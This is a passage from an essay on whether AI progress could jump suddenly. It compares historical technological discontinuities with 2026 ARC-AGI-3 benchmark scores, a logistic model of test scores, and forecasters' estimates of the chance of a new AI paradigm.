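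This fits a pattern that Grace noticed in older technologies. Fifteen of AI Impacts' 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those, a jump coincided with a change in rate. In 1987, for example, a new ceramic material raised the highest temperature at which a superconductor works by about 140 years' worth of progress. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, forecasters who see a jump should expect faster progress after it than before.

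### ARC-AGI-3

Scores on a single benchmark can move very differently from the index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player must work out by playing, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

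These scores are comparable because the foundation ran the models with the same standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. With a different harness, which used OpenAI's tools for managing the model's memory, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day. Changing the harness added 37 points, more than the improvement from July to September.

Under AI Impacts' rules, the rise to 30% can't count as a discontinuity because only one record came before it. Two records came before the next rise, to 62.7%, but they are only four months apart.

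A jump in a score can also come from steady improvement in the model. In a simple model of a test,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, and s is how sharply the score responds to the difference. While C is far below D, the score stays near zero and large improvements are almost invisible. As C approaches D, the score rises steeply, and then it levels off near 100%.

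Converting each score p into ln(p / (1 − p)) undoes this effect, because the converted score rises in a straight line if ability does. The three ARC-AGI-3 scores become −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5. The first rise, of about 4.5, took some four months, and the second, of about 1.4, took six weeks. Both are roughly 1 a month, so on this scale there was no clear acceleration. Grace (2013) points out that progress that is slowing down by one measure is always speeding up by another. Three scores from different companies' models can't establish a trend, and the converted values of very low scores are sensitive to tiny errors, but a sudden change in ability isn't needed to explain these results.

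An average over many tests smooths out such rises. Suppose there are ten tests, and every three months models go from failing to passing one of them. Each test shows a sudden jump, but the average rises steadily by 10 points a quarter. The whole rise on ARC-AGI-3 would add only 1.6 points to a plain average of 38 tests, the number used in the *Rosetta Stone* paper.

Researchers also tend to build new tests around tasks that current models can't do. Scores therefore start near zero, and any improvement looks dramatic. Anyone who follows only the newest tests has the same selection problem as AI Impacts, which searched specifically for jumps.

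The average also hides differences between abilities. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. But on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A smooth index is good evidence that AI as a whole hasn't jumped, but much weaker evidence about a particular ability. Learning an unfamiliar job without help, for example, could matter more than all the other abilities and might have little weight in the index.

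### How far this applies to a new paradigm

Sempere adjusted his estimate for AI to a 30% chance of a large, robust discontinuity at some point, with perhaps a 2% chance a year of it arriving if it comes at all. Together, these give about a 5% chance over the next ten years. He says he reached these numbers by feel. They are also hard to apply to algorithmic efficiency, because a large discontinuity means a hundred years of progress at once, and no insight could deliver that much in a field that improves several-fold a year.

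The capability index has a different limitation. Nearly all the models that set its trend are LLMs, so the trend is weak evidence about a method that doesn't build on them. Similarly, chemical explosives improved about fourfold in a thousand years, from half to twice the power of TNT. Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb by extending that trend, because the bomb depended on physics that scientists had only just discovered.

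Nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor both came from new basic science, which Byrnes thinks AI also needs. But most scientific breakthroughs don't cause jumps. Grace looked at a list that seemed to include about 70 breakthroughs of similar importance from the twentieth century, though many of them didn't immediately give people a new ability. Penicillin was on the list, and AI Impacts found no discontinuity in American syphilis deaths when doctors began using it, partly because earlier treatments had already improved so much. Byrnes concedes in *Foom & Doom 1* that history counts against his view, and bases his argument on the cortex instead.

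Some of the historical jumps resemble his scenario in another way. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further year by year, but until 1919 none could cross the Atlantic without stopping, so ships held the record for the fastest crossing. The first plane with enough range crossed about four times faster than the fastest liner, so the record jumped even though planes had improved gradually. A brain-like AI could similarly improve for years on tasks that nobody pays for before overtaking LLMs on tasks people care about.

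One reader of Sempere's post thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was almost useless for judging risk, because a historian who does enough research can nearly always find specialists who saw an invention coming. The reader suggested asking instead whether the invention was sudden for the people who had to respond to it, such as the rulers of Japan when large foreign ships arrived.

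Grace thinks an observer could have predicted one such jump. To cross an ocean, an unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast, so the first missile with enough range was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Anyone tracking the speed of rockets in the 1950s could have seen that they would soon be fast enough, even while they were still too slow to cross an ocean. To get the same warning about a brain-like method, someone would have to measure how its need for data and compute was falling while it still couldn't compete with LLMs.
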